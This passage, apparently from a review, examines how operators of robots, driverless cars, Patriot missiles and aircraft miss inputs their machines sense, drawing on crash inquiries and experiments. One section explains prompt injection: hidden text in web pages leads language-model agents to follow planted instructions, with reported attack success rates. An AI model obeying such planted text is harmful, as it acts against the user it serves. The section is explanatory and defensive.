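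The first step is the hardest to get right because a picture doesn't show what lies outside it. In *SPOT* (2026), operators controlled a humanoid robot that had to retrieve several objects with both hands. Narrowing the display slowed them more than removing depth vision or image stabilisation did, because they lost sight of one object and had to search for it. They knew to search because they knew the object existed, but an operator has no reason to search for a hazard that never appeared in the picture.

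*ViewVR* (2025) compared a fixed camera on a robot's head with one that the operator could move. People completed 77.78% of tasks with the movable camera and 62.96% with the fixed one, but they found the movable camera more mentally demanding, effortful and frustrating, partly because it gave some of them motion sickness. The percentages would fit 21 and 17 successes in 27 attempts, so the difference may be only a few trials. All the objects were also within the fixed camera's view, so the experiment did not test the main benefit of looking around. The robot's own joints often blocked part of the head camera's view, and a second camera on the wrist was too close to show the target container well, so the researchers plan to add a third.

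### Driving a car from a distance

Companies that run driverless cars use remote operators as a fallback. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes. In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself, and the operator advises it or responds when it needs help.

Few researchers have tested either with full-sized vehicles. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki, 2026) lists eight earlier studies that used real vehicles. Five give no number of participants, and the other three had eight each.

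Kuczma and colleagues asked 18 people, mostly students, to drive a car-sized electric vehicle remotely around an obstacle course about 40 metres long. Each person drove the course three times, with a different display each time. One showed video from three cameras. Another showed a view from above, drawn from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The third combined front-camera video with a lidar view from directly overhead.

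The combined display scored 77.9 out of 100 for usability and 34.58 out of 100 for workload (lower is better). It scored better than the lidar display on both measures (p ≤ 0.0001 and p = 0.01) and better than the camera display by a narrower margin (p = 0.043). It also shortened driving times (p = 0.0461).

Earlier research had suggested the opposite. In one experiment with a mobile robot, adding depth data to video appeared to increase workload and worsen performance. In another, 150 people recruited online looked at views from above without driving, and sometimes found it harder to spot important features. Kuczma and colleagues think that active driving explains the difference. This is plausible, since a driver squeezing past an obstacle needs to know how far away it is, whereas an observer mainly needs to recognise it. However, although the drivers finished faster and felt more comfortable,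 they did not necessarily notice more of their surroundings.

The engineers had placed the sensors to suit autonomous driving, as is likely on any car that people drive remotely only when the automation needs help. The cameras were 60 centimetres above the ground, well below a normal driver's eyes. The lidar displays also left out points that a filter had classified as ground, using a 20-centimetre height threshold, so a low object could be missing from the overhead view even if the laser had detected it.

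Delay adds to these difficulties because the operator sees where the car was a moment earlier. If the picture takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the command takes 0.1 seconds to return, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres during these delays, in addition to the distance it covers while the operator reacts and the car brakes.

*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) examines network delay in camera-based lane keeping and describes how control fails as the picture and the steering get further out of sync. Software did the steering, so the results do not show how well people would cope. Kuczma and colleagues kept the delay in their video link to 25 milliseconds or less but did not measure the total delay. Their operators also sat in the same car park as the vehicle, so the study's results may not hold for a driver hundreds of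 miles away who depends on a mobile network.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the next lane, where a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also hit her. Cruise (2024) later gave a California regulator two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company had dealt with the authorities, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes.

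The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. After that, the car's software recognised her only intermittently, most recently 0.3 seconds before the car reached her. It still detected something in the road ahead and began to brake, but the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

The software then had to work out where on the car the impact had occurred, using tracking data from the moments before. By then the lidar sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, attributes this limited detection to the car's body blocking the sensors' view. The software placed the pedestrian beside the car instead of in front of it, and classified the crash as a side impact.

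Because of this mistake, the car tried to pull over into the outermost lane, as its rules required after a side collision. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mapping error led the software to reject that position. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, dragging the pedestrian underneath.

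Other sensors registered evidence of this. A wide-angle camera on the left showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The wheel sensors detected one rear wheel turning differently from the others, and the software responded as it would to a malfunction and stopped the car. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed to the accident.

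The sensors were therefore only part of the problem. A person watching the left-hand camera's feed might have seen what the software had failed to recognise. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could see different things depending on which recording they had, and when.

| Recording | When it became available | What it showed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-second video | Within seconds | The collision only |
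| Live video and sound | Within 5 seconds | The car already pulling over |
| 14-second video | About 3 minutes later | The collision, but not the dragging |
| 45-second video from nine cameras | Nearly 5 hours later | The collision and the dragging |

Koopman concludes that the remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. According to notes from an internal interview, one operator saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and heard bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. The notes quoted in Cruise's filing do not mention anyone seeing the pedestrian under the moving car. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either operator because one declined and the other did not reply.

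The staff had almost no chance to intervene, whatever they saw. The car began to move again 1.83 seconds after the impact and made its final stop at 8.8 seconds. An operator who connected at 5 seconds would have had less than 4 seconds to understand the scene and act. Exponent cites research in which drivers who were already watching the road took about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected hazards at night.

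The missing footage also affected what the company believed. Cruise's incident team initially classified the accident as minor because the remote staff had described it that way. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer used data from the remote assistance centre to work out that the car had moved again, probably with the pedestrian underneath. The full video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but employees were not told until 6:28. A contractor at the scene, however, had seen a trail of blood leading to the car and had some understanding of what had happened.

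### A Tornado classified as a missile

The crew of a Patriot air defence battery can be close to their equipment but still depend entirely on its sensors, because the aircraft on their screens are miles away. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

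Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software relied on the aircraft's flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. The flight profile criteria were very broad because they covered many types of missile from around the world. The Tornado met them when it began its descent.

The identification system, IFF (identification friend or foe), sends a coded signal to an aircraft and waits for an automatic reply. It gets no reply from a missile or from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, a failure that might not show in the cockpit. The crew had checked the switches and did not know they were flying without identification. The battery could interrogate aircraft in the encrypted mode, but it did not have the codes for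 a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

A symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide how to respond. The symbol did not show that the software defined such missiles broadly enough that a descending aircraft could fit the definition. The software had merged the two situations into one category, and the display showed the crew only that category.

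Different training could have made the crew more suspicious. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats but included little on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The Army already had evidence that the software made such mistakes. Hawley (2007), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of operational tests had revealed classification problems, but that this information never reached operator training. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in the invasion hit friendly aircraft. Hawley warns against blaming the operators too much, since they largely did what the Army had taught them.

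*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry agreed that an encrypted reply would have prevented the attack, but it also listed the broad criteria, missing codes, training and flight routes as contributory factors. The British explanation is more useful for preventing another accident, because transponders will sometimes fail and crews need another way to recognise friendly aircraft.

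### Foreseeing what will trigger a weapon

The Patriot crew had to approve the attack, but they had so little time that their approval added little to the software's judgment. The problem is harder with weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, points out that these weapons are triggered by their surroundings. The person who activates one therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

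Boulanin and colleagues argue that the user of such a weapon must be reasonably certain about the effects of an attack and able to limit them as the law requires. They do not conclude that such weapons are impossible to control. They propose restrictions on the weapon, such as its targets and how long it operates, and on where people use it, along with arrangements for people to supervise it and intervene.

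The Tornado inquiry suggests how each measure might have helped. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have would have been narrower. Flight routes planned around the batteries' positions might have kept the aircraft away from them. A crew trained to look for false alarms might have held fire. The first two measures would not have depended on the crew understanding the software.

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, distinguishes between predicting what a system will do and understanding why it does it. Patriot crews could have expected correct classifications on most days without knowing which features produced them. Puscas, also writing for UNIDIR, adds that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that machine learning makes both more likely. If a weapon keeps learning after operators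 have trained on it, their mental models can go out of date, so they will need more training. An interface that explains more of the software's reasoning may help, but it also gives the operator more to interpret.

Neither institute measured how accurately operators predict a weapon's behaviour. They based their conclusions on how the weapons work, on legal analysis and on research into other kinds of automation.

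### When the operator has other sources

A remote operator may have information that the platform lacks, because a control room can receive maps, radio reports and data from other vehicles, and the operator can also use knowledge that the software doesn't have. Patriot's designers relied on operators having this outside information. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a decision process in which the radar detects and classifies an object, and people then use outside information to work out what it is and whose it is.

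The Tornado accident supports this reply, because the battery's crew lacked that outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the aircraft as friendly.

The extra source, however, has to be unlikely to fail in the same way as the first. A second camera on the same car can show what the first one misses, as the left-hand camera did in San Francisco, but fog may affect both. A report from another radar is less useful if it repeats the first radar's classification. Someone at the scene does not share the platform's blind spots. Eight minutes after the Cruise collision, emergency responders used the car's communication system to ask the remote staff to keep the car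 still while they freed the pedestrian.

Better information also does not help an operator who misunderstands what a command will do. After the Tornado accident, Patriot commanders kept their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing its pilot. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. An Army board later decided that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, but Hawley considers that conclusion hindsight bias.

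The operator also needs time. Koopman argues that a driverless car should wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. Cruise had been heavily criticized for cars that stopped and blocked the road, so it had a reason to prefer that they pull over quickly. Waiting is clearly better when a pedestrian may be under the car, but the remote staff would still have to check the left-hand camera before letting the car move.

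## Inputs that machines detect and people do not

The remote staff in San Francisco and the missile crew in Kuwait had less information than their machines' sensors collected. The same can be true of an operator on the spot with a clear view of the surroundings. When a system responds to an input that the operator cannot detect, it seems to act for no reason.

### Braking on an empty road

Driver-assistance systems sometimes brake sharply when the lane ahead is clear, which drivers call phantom braking. Drivers cannperceive some possible triggers, such as a strong radar echo from a metal sign or a wrong speed limit in the car's stored map. They can see others but would see no reason to brake for them. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* reports that truckers have described false braking set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on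 a curve.

NHTSA investigated phantom braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from February 2022 to June 2026. Its report, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 to Tesla, or about 25,900 without duplicates, which is one for every 27 cars. The car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. Many drivers reported sunshine and shadows on the road, and most pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

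NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case without action, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said the closure did not mean that no defect exists. A rough calculation supports its view of typical events. If a car at 70 mph loses 15 mph in two seconds, a driver following one second behind has almost six seconds before hitting it. But one owner interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) described dropping from 80 mph to about 40 almost instantly, which would leave the driver behind about two seconds.

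The complaint counts do not measure how often the braking happened. NHTSA noticed that complaints rose with publicity, including news about the investigation. They later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. In early 2022, Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem. The updates may explain much of the fall, but some owners may have stopped reporting the braking.

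### How drivers explain it

Several of the owners interviewed blamed phantom braking on Tesla's decision to stop using radar. They may have been partly right, since NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the timing of that change. However, this only explains why phantom braking might have become more common, and does not help a driver predict which shadow will cause it.

A cruder theory can be more useful. A Washington Post analysis of complaints, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), found that about a third of the sudden slowdowns happened on two-lane roads, for example when a truck was approaching in the distance. One owner in Alabama had noticed that her car braked when traffic was coming towards her. She could see the traffic and be ready without knowing how the software classified it.

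Such theories are hard to check on a public road. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, checked one on a private test site. Their self-driving car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the cause. The researchers had modified the planning software to sort each scene into categories before choosing a path, and a screen showed the driver the results. Just before the car stopped, the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" rose sharply, although there was no vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place again.

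The driver's explanation was reasonable, because the cone was the only unusual thing in view. The display corrected it but did not identify the hidden input. As Kenny and colleagues acknowledge, their method shows which category the software has chosen but not why.

### Signals supplied on purpose

Someone who knows which signals a machine responds to can send them deliberately. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University showed that voice assistants would obey commands carried by ultrasound, which people cannot hear. Two years later, a team from the University of Michigan and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo showed that microphones could respond to changes in a beam of light as if the changes were sound. A command sent by light could open a garage door, and a person in the room might notice the spot of light but would have no reason to connect it with the door.

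In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University showed that camera-based driver-assistance systems could react to projected images of people and road signs. Some images appeared so briefly that a driver would probably miss them.

Most defences against these tricks detect differences between the false signal and a real one. An ultrasonic command leaves traces in the recording that ordinary speech does not. A narrow beam of light may reach only one of a device's microphones, whereas a voice reaches them all. A projected pedestrian has no depth, and the Ben-Gurion team trained software to check for this and other inconsistencies. The software separated projections from real objects very reliably in the team's own tests. However, a check designed for one kind of false signal may not catch another.

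Safety checks designed for accidental faults may not be enough either. In slides presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization, Boeing (2026) explains that several aircraft systems compare satellite-derived positions with data from other sensors. Designers intended these comparisons to catch signal failures, and nobody has quantified how well they work against deliberately false signals.

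### False satellite positions

Signals from GPS and other positioning satellites are weak when they reach the Earth, so a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming blocks the signals, and the receiver can no longer calculate its position. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, so the receiver calculates the wrong position or time. Militaries do most of the jamming and spoofing, to divert drones and missiles, but it also affects civilian ships and aircraft. *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), by OPSGROUP, an association of flight crews and operators, found no example of a targeted attack on a civilian aircraft.

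The airline association IATA tracks losses of GPS in recorded flight data. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a provisional rate of 57.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing.

OPSGROUP estimated that spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in the summer of 2024, up from 300 earlier that year. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, April 2026) gave an estimate of about 900 flights a day affected by GPS interference. The two counts may cover different kinds of events, so they do not prove that the problem has shrunk.

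GPS interference at sea surged when the US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. That day it disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the region, according to figures from the shipping intelligence firm Windward (cited in Hunt, 2026, *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*). By 7 March the daily figure was over 1,650 (Shukla, 2026, *GPS Jamming Explained*). Lloyd's List Intelligence counted only 655 affected vessels between the start of the war and 3 March, so the totals depend heavily on the method. The problem extends beyond one region, and a Georgia Tech study identified 22 spoofing hot spots (RNTF, 2026, *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots*).

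#### What crews can see

Some false positions are obvious, such as those in the Gulf that placed ships at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. A half-mile error in open water gives no such clue. When the Royal Majesty lost GPS in 1995, its receiver at least marked the data as invalid. Kassas points out in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* that a spoofed receiver can appear to work normally. It can also mislead other crews, because ships broadcast their GPS positions to each other to avoid collisions.

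In a cockpit, the signs of false GPS signals include a clock that shows the wrong time, a map that shifts by miles and disagreement between position sources. The most alarming sign is a false "pull up" warning. Modern ground proximity warning systems compare the aircraft's GPS position with a stored terrain map, so a false position can trigger the warning when the aircraft is far from any mountains. A pilot who thinks the system only measures the distance to the ground would be unable to explain the warning. OPSGROUP found that crews lacked technical information about which aircraft systems use GPS, and had conflicting guidance and incomplete procedures.

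The effects can also outlast the interference. OPSGROUP reported that ground proximity warnings do not work correctly after spoofing, even once GPS returns, and that a receiver may look normal while still holding false data. The system may then fail to give a needed warning as well as give false ones.

Franklin (2026) explains in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* that crews may not know at first whether they have a technical fault or are in an area of interference. Reports from other crews can help, because several ships' receivers are unlikely to break down at once. Late on 29 January 2026, the crews of seven ships approaching Long Beach, California, got on the radio during GPS interference, according to *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026).

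Aircraft can usually navigate without GPS, but they have fewer options in bad weather. On 25 December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crew lost GPS near Grozny in Russia and failed twice to land there in fog. The aircraft later crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president attributed the crash to Russian air defence missiles that exploded near the aircraft. Hunt quotes two navigation specialists who think that the crew would have landed as planned without the GPS interference, which would make the interference a contributing factor but not the main cause.

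### Text that only the agent reads

Software agents built on language models can also read text that their users never see. An agent reads web pages, emails and files and acts for its user, for example by filling in a form. These sources may contain hidden text, such as white words on a white background or notes in a page's code. The model receives the user's request and the page's contents as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions that somebody has planted in the page. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

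In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic published test results for a version of its Claude model that operates a web browser. Planted instructions succeeded in 23.6% of attempts without special defences and in 11.2% with them. In a smaller test of browser-specific attacks, including form fields invisible to people, the defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. That November, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for a newer model, on a different test in which the attacker could try repeatedly. These rates depend on the attacks the testers chose, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

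The page looks ordinary to the user, even on close inspection, so the agent's action seems to have no cause. Users have a better chance of catching the problem if the agent must ask them before it sends money or deletes files, because they can recognise an action they did not request without knowing what prompted it.

### Does knowing about the input help?

A driver who knows that shadows can trigger braking still cannot tell which shadow will do it. One Tesla user quoted in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) keeps a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override sudden braking. This habit prepares the driver for braking they cannot predict, but they could also override the brakes when there really is something ahead.

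Kenny and colleagues followed their road tests with an online study of 120 people. Participants who saw the software's category for each event agreed less with the driver's mistaken theory than those who saw a generic explanation (average ratings of 3.37 and 5.46). But participants only rated a theory about something that had already happened, and did not have to predict what the car would do next.

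In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots false readings on three simulated flights. The most experienced group responded after an average of 42 seconds and the beginners after 52, but all the pilots seem to have assumed at first that an instrument or radio had failed.

Durieux and colleagues attribute this to a lack of awareness of spoofing. That explanation is hard to judge because two of their three scenarios involved falsified airspeed. A real Cessna 172 measures airspeed from air pressure, not GPS, so a pilot who knew this would have had good reason to suspect a faulty instrument.

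Pilots who recognise a false signal may still have to respond to it. In *A View from the Cockpit*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) put 30 Airbus A320 pilots through simulated attacks on three safety systems. One attack produced repeated collision warnings about aircraft that did not exist. Most pilots realised that the warnings were false, but the rules require pilots to obey them. On average, they followed more than four warnings before reducing the system's alert level. Eleven eventually switched the system off, which stopped the false warnings but would also have stopped any real ones.

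Something similar is happening on real flights. Ron Hay, president of an international pilots' federation, told Hunt that false terrain warnings are becoming accepted as normal and that pilots may lose trust in critical safety systems. Knowing about a hidden input can therefore make pilots slower to respond to a real warning.

*Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) tested how a warning affected pilots in a simulator. The pilots had to turn at a set distance from a radio beacon. For one group, the needle pointing to the beacon swung round too early, as if the aircraft had already passed it. Each pilot flew the approach twice, once after air traffic control warned that a cyber-attack might have compromised the aircraft's systems and once without a warning.

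| Beacon signal | Turned correctly with a warning | Turned correctly without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| False | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Normal | 8 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The warning seemed to help when the signal was false and to do harm when it was normal, although neither difference was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the results can show how accurate a warning has to be. Let p be the chance that the signal really is false when a warning arrives. The warning improves the pilots' overall success rate if

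0.70p + 0.73(1 − p) > 0.40p + 1.00(1 − p)

This is true when p is above about 0.48, so the warning would have to be right roughly half the time. That threshold applies only to a warning this vague, which did not identify the beacon as the suspect input. A pilot who knew to distrust the beacon could have ignored it and relied on the other readings.

Airline crews often have more specific knowledge, because much of the interference occurs in known regions. Most Finnair flights heading south from Helsinki encounter it, according to the airline's chief flight instructor. IATA advises airlines to check before departure whether routes and approaches that do not need GPS are available. Crews can then anticipate when GPS will become unreliable, but they find it harder to know when they can trust it again. IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover, by which time an airliner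 may be hundreds of kilometres from the interference.

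## Ways to show operators what a system can sense and do

Airline crews who know where GPS interference is common can plan for it before they take off. Most operators don't have comparable information about their system's limits. Designers can mark those limits on the machine, on a display or in the surroundings, and instructors can teach them in advance. Engineers can also change the machine so that operators need to know less about its limits. Researchers have tested displays and training more often than changes to the machine, but they have measured such different things that their results are hard to rank.

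### Marking a robot's field of view

Wang and colleagues tried four ways of showing people how narrow the robot Pepper's field of view is (54.4 degrees). The 41 participants wore augmented-reality headsets, which draw graphics over the wearer's view of the room. To finish a model aeroplane, they needed parts and tools from a table in front of the robot. They asked for the objects they thought Pepper could see and said they would fetch the others themselves. The experimenters never told them whether they were right.

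| Indicator | What participants saw | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pepper's ordinary face | 27 of 41 (66%) | 9.6 s |
| Blocks by the eyes | A block on the outer side of each eye | 29 of 41 (71%) | 9.5 s |
| Extended blocks | Panels running from the eyes to the table | 17 of 21 (81%) | 6.6 s |
| Deepened eye sockets | Eyes set further back in the head | 35 of 41 (85%) | 11.0 s |
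| Blocks on the table | Blocks marking where the view ends | 19 of 20 (95%) | 11.4 s |

To deepen the sockets, the researchers moved each virtual eyeball back until lines from its centre past the edges of the socket formed an angle of 54.4 degrees. For a socket of width w, the centre has to be at a depth of

(w/2) ÷ tan 27.2° ≈ 0.97w

With deep sockets, the eye sits about as far back as the socket is wide. A manufacturer could build these sockets into a robot's head, so nobody would need a headset. Wang and colleagues suggest that deep sockets work because people can compare them with their own eyes. Blocks beside the eyes produced only two more correct answers than no indicator, although they should work in much the same way, since most people have cupped their hands around their eyes.

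The 66% without an indicator is only slightly higher than the score of about 62.5% that someone would have got by assuming that Pepper could see everything. Two of the four objects were always in Pepper's view, one was in view half the time, and one never was. The researchers tested each result against 50%, which is an easy standard to beat here, and did not test each indicator directly against having none.

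Participants' confidence did not differ between the conditions, averaging 5.3 to 6.2 out of 7. People with no indicator were wrong a third of the time but felt about as sure as people who were nearly always right, so they had little sense that they were guessing.

Four participants thought the panels in the extended blocks were beams showing what Pepper could see, when they were meant to show what it could not. The headset can only add light to the wearer's view, not block it, so the panels looked translucent and objects behind them seemed to be lit up. One participant thought the robot had "highlighted" the tool. The four rated their confidence at 6.5 on average, compared with 5.57 for people who were wrong without an indicator. Wang and colleagues suggest rectangular panels, or a headset that shows the room on video and can hide objects completely, but they have not tested either.

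The blocks on the table avoided this confusion, but they took longer to interpret than the extended blocks, and some participants had to work out how they related to the robot's eyes. The accuracy of these two designs is hard to compare because each participant saw only one of them. The gap between 17 of 21 and 19 of 20 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34, Fisher's exact test). Whichever of the two designs participants saw also came last, after three rounds of practice with the task. The participants came from one university and were 21 years old on average, and more than half had some experience with robots.

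This kind of indicator shows only where the camera points. It doesn't show what the robot can recognise, and Pepper might fail to recognise a screwdriver in the middle of its view. Deep eye sockets would also mislead people about a robot that relies on a laser scanner in its base.

### Showing how close cruise control is to its limit

A car's limits change from second to second, so a fixed mark is not enough. Seppelt and Lee built a dashboard display for adaptive cruise control (ACC) that showed the driver's gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast it was closing. It used two measures:

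time headway = distance ÷ own speed

time to collision = distance ÷ closing speed

A car travelling at 25 m/s, 37.5 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, has a headway of 1.5 seconds and a time to collision of 7.5 seconds. A yellow shape on the display moved down as headway shrank, grew taller as time to collision fell, and widened as closing speed rose. The shape was a triangle, like a yield sign, while the car was catching up. Dashed lines marked the point at which the situation required braking harder than the system's limit of 0.28 g.

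Twenty-four people drove a simulator, some with the display and some without. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead repeatedly braked harder than adaptive cruise control (ACC) could. Drivers without the display took longer to brake as these shortfalls became more severe, but drivers with it responded at about the same speed each time. There were five collisions without the display and none with it (p = 0.025). That test assumes the collisions were independent, although one driver may have had more than one.

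The display helped drivers deal with the limit on ACC's braking, but it did not measurably help when rain made the sensor lose the vehicle ahead. Its colour faded as the rain grew heavier, and its shape froze when the sensor failed. Seppelt and Lee think the fading colour hid the frozen shape, which was the more useful sign. Drivers also tended to switch ACC off in the rain, which left only 46 braking responses to analyse.

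It is unclear whether drivers learned anything about adaptive cruise control (ACC). The researchers had told everyone about the 0.28 g limit, but they did not explain what the dashed lines meant. They also paid a bonus for keeping a headway of 1.5 seconds, which the display made easier to judge. The display helped people follow more consistently even when they were driving manually, so some of the benefit probably came from better information about the road. The simulated ACC could also fail 44 times in a 20-minute drive, far more often than a real one would.

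The comparison with no display doesn't show whether an ordinary warning would have worked as well. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, tested this with 48 drivers. Those who had continuous information about how close adaptive cruise control (ACC) was to its limits relied on it more appropriately, stepped in early more often, and understood it better than those who had only warnings. In a second experiment, a display that combined pictures and sound worked better than either alone.

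### Reliability displays in partially automated cars

In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) tested a display for cars that control both steering and speed. As the automation approached a limit, a cloud on the instrument cluster grew and changed from yellow to red. A message showed the reason, such as a sharp bend, and what the driver should do. Falling notes and vibrations in the steering wheel signalled that the automation was handing back control. A comparison group had an ordinary visual display.

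Forty drivers aged 39 to 65 used a simulator in three sessions over three weeks. They all first read a tutorial on the four situations in which the automation might stop working: bends, traffic jams, fog and worn road markings. The researchers then measured what the drivers knew and how well they drove after the automation stopped steering or braking.

| Situation | Knowledge with the richer display | Driving with the richer display |
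|---|---|---|
| Bends | Better on one question | No clear difference |
| Traffic jams | Better on one question | No clear difference |
| Fog | No clear difference | Closer to the lane centre (about 0.30 m off, against 0.43 m) |
| Worn markings | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Drivers' knowledge and driving never improved in the same situation. Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers had time to read the message before a bend and so learned about the limit. In fog, they had only about three seconds and may have reacted to the cloud out of the corner of their eye. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it afterwards and did not test it separately.

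The gains in knowledge were also modest. The richer display made a significant difference to only two of the 12 questions (p = 0.029 and p = 0.032), and neither result would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. One of those questions was whether ACC can always brake enough to match the vehicle ahead. Even with the richer display and the tutorial, drivers averaged less than 4 out of 10 for accuracy on it. Written descriptions of a robot's senses had a similarly weak effect in Thellman and Ziemke's experiment.

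A display can warn of a limit only if the system detects that it is near one. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied silent failures, in which the car misses a hazard and gives no alert. The simulated windshield showed the car's planned path, boxes around the objects it had detected, or both. When the car missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian had no box, or the path ran straight through them.

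A display of what the car has detected, or of the path it plans to take, lets the driver compare the system's observations with their own. If the display draws boxes around detected objects, the driver has to notice that a box is missing, which people are bad at. If it shows the planned path, a path through a pedestrian is a visible sign of trouble, although it could mean either that the car missed the person or that it planned badly.

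Each of the 48 drivers experienced six silent failures, with either one type of display or none. The boxes increased drivers' self-rated awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased trust the most. The analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by improving awareness. If so, the display that increased trust the most was not necessarily the one that best prepared drivers to take over.

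### Explaining how the machine works

Drivers and co-workers might make better use of a display if they knew more about the machine. In *Why robots should be technical* (Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues, 2020), 122 people watched videos of someone teaching a robot the name of an object. The robot could identify an object only by a printed marker, understood only certain phrases and followed a fixed sequence of steps. In one video, the person turned the marker away from the camera. In another, they said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup", and in the third, they gave the name before showing the object. Participants had to explain what went wrong.

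One group first watched an instruction video about the robot's hardware and software. Another saw a live display of what the robot was detecting, which words it had recognised and which step it was on. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither.

The group with both the instruction video and the live display explained significantly more errors than each of the other groups (p = 0.0002 against the group with neither). The video alone did not significantly raise the total (p = 0.22), though it seems to have helped with the marker error (p = 0.016). The group with only the live display did not differ significantly from the group with neither in explaining the other two errors (p = 0.66 and p = 0.25). The experiment therefore does not establish that the display alone made people worse at explaining them, although Hindemith and colleagues write that it seemed to.

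It makes sense that people needed both. They need the red box around a marker to tell whether the robot has found it, but the box means little to them unless they know that the robot depends on markers. Pilots likewise need to know a mode's rule and to see the values it depends on.

People who explained all three errors also rated the robot as less human-like than people who explained none. Understanding the technology may have made the robot seem less human, or people who already assumed the robot was less human-like may have found the errors easier to explain. The experiment tested whether participants could explain recorded mistakes, so it does not show whether they would have avoided those mistakes themselves.

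#### Letting pilots find the failed sensor

Pilots can also learn how a system works by diagnosing its failures. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, 45 Dutch general aviation pilots received two hours of autopilot training in a simulator. They all first learned how the autopilot worked and then practised with failures. One group was told the problem and the solution before each exercise. Another had to find both without help. A third had to find them with two hints, the first about the likely cause and the second about the solution. Everyone then repeated the exercise knowing the answer.

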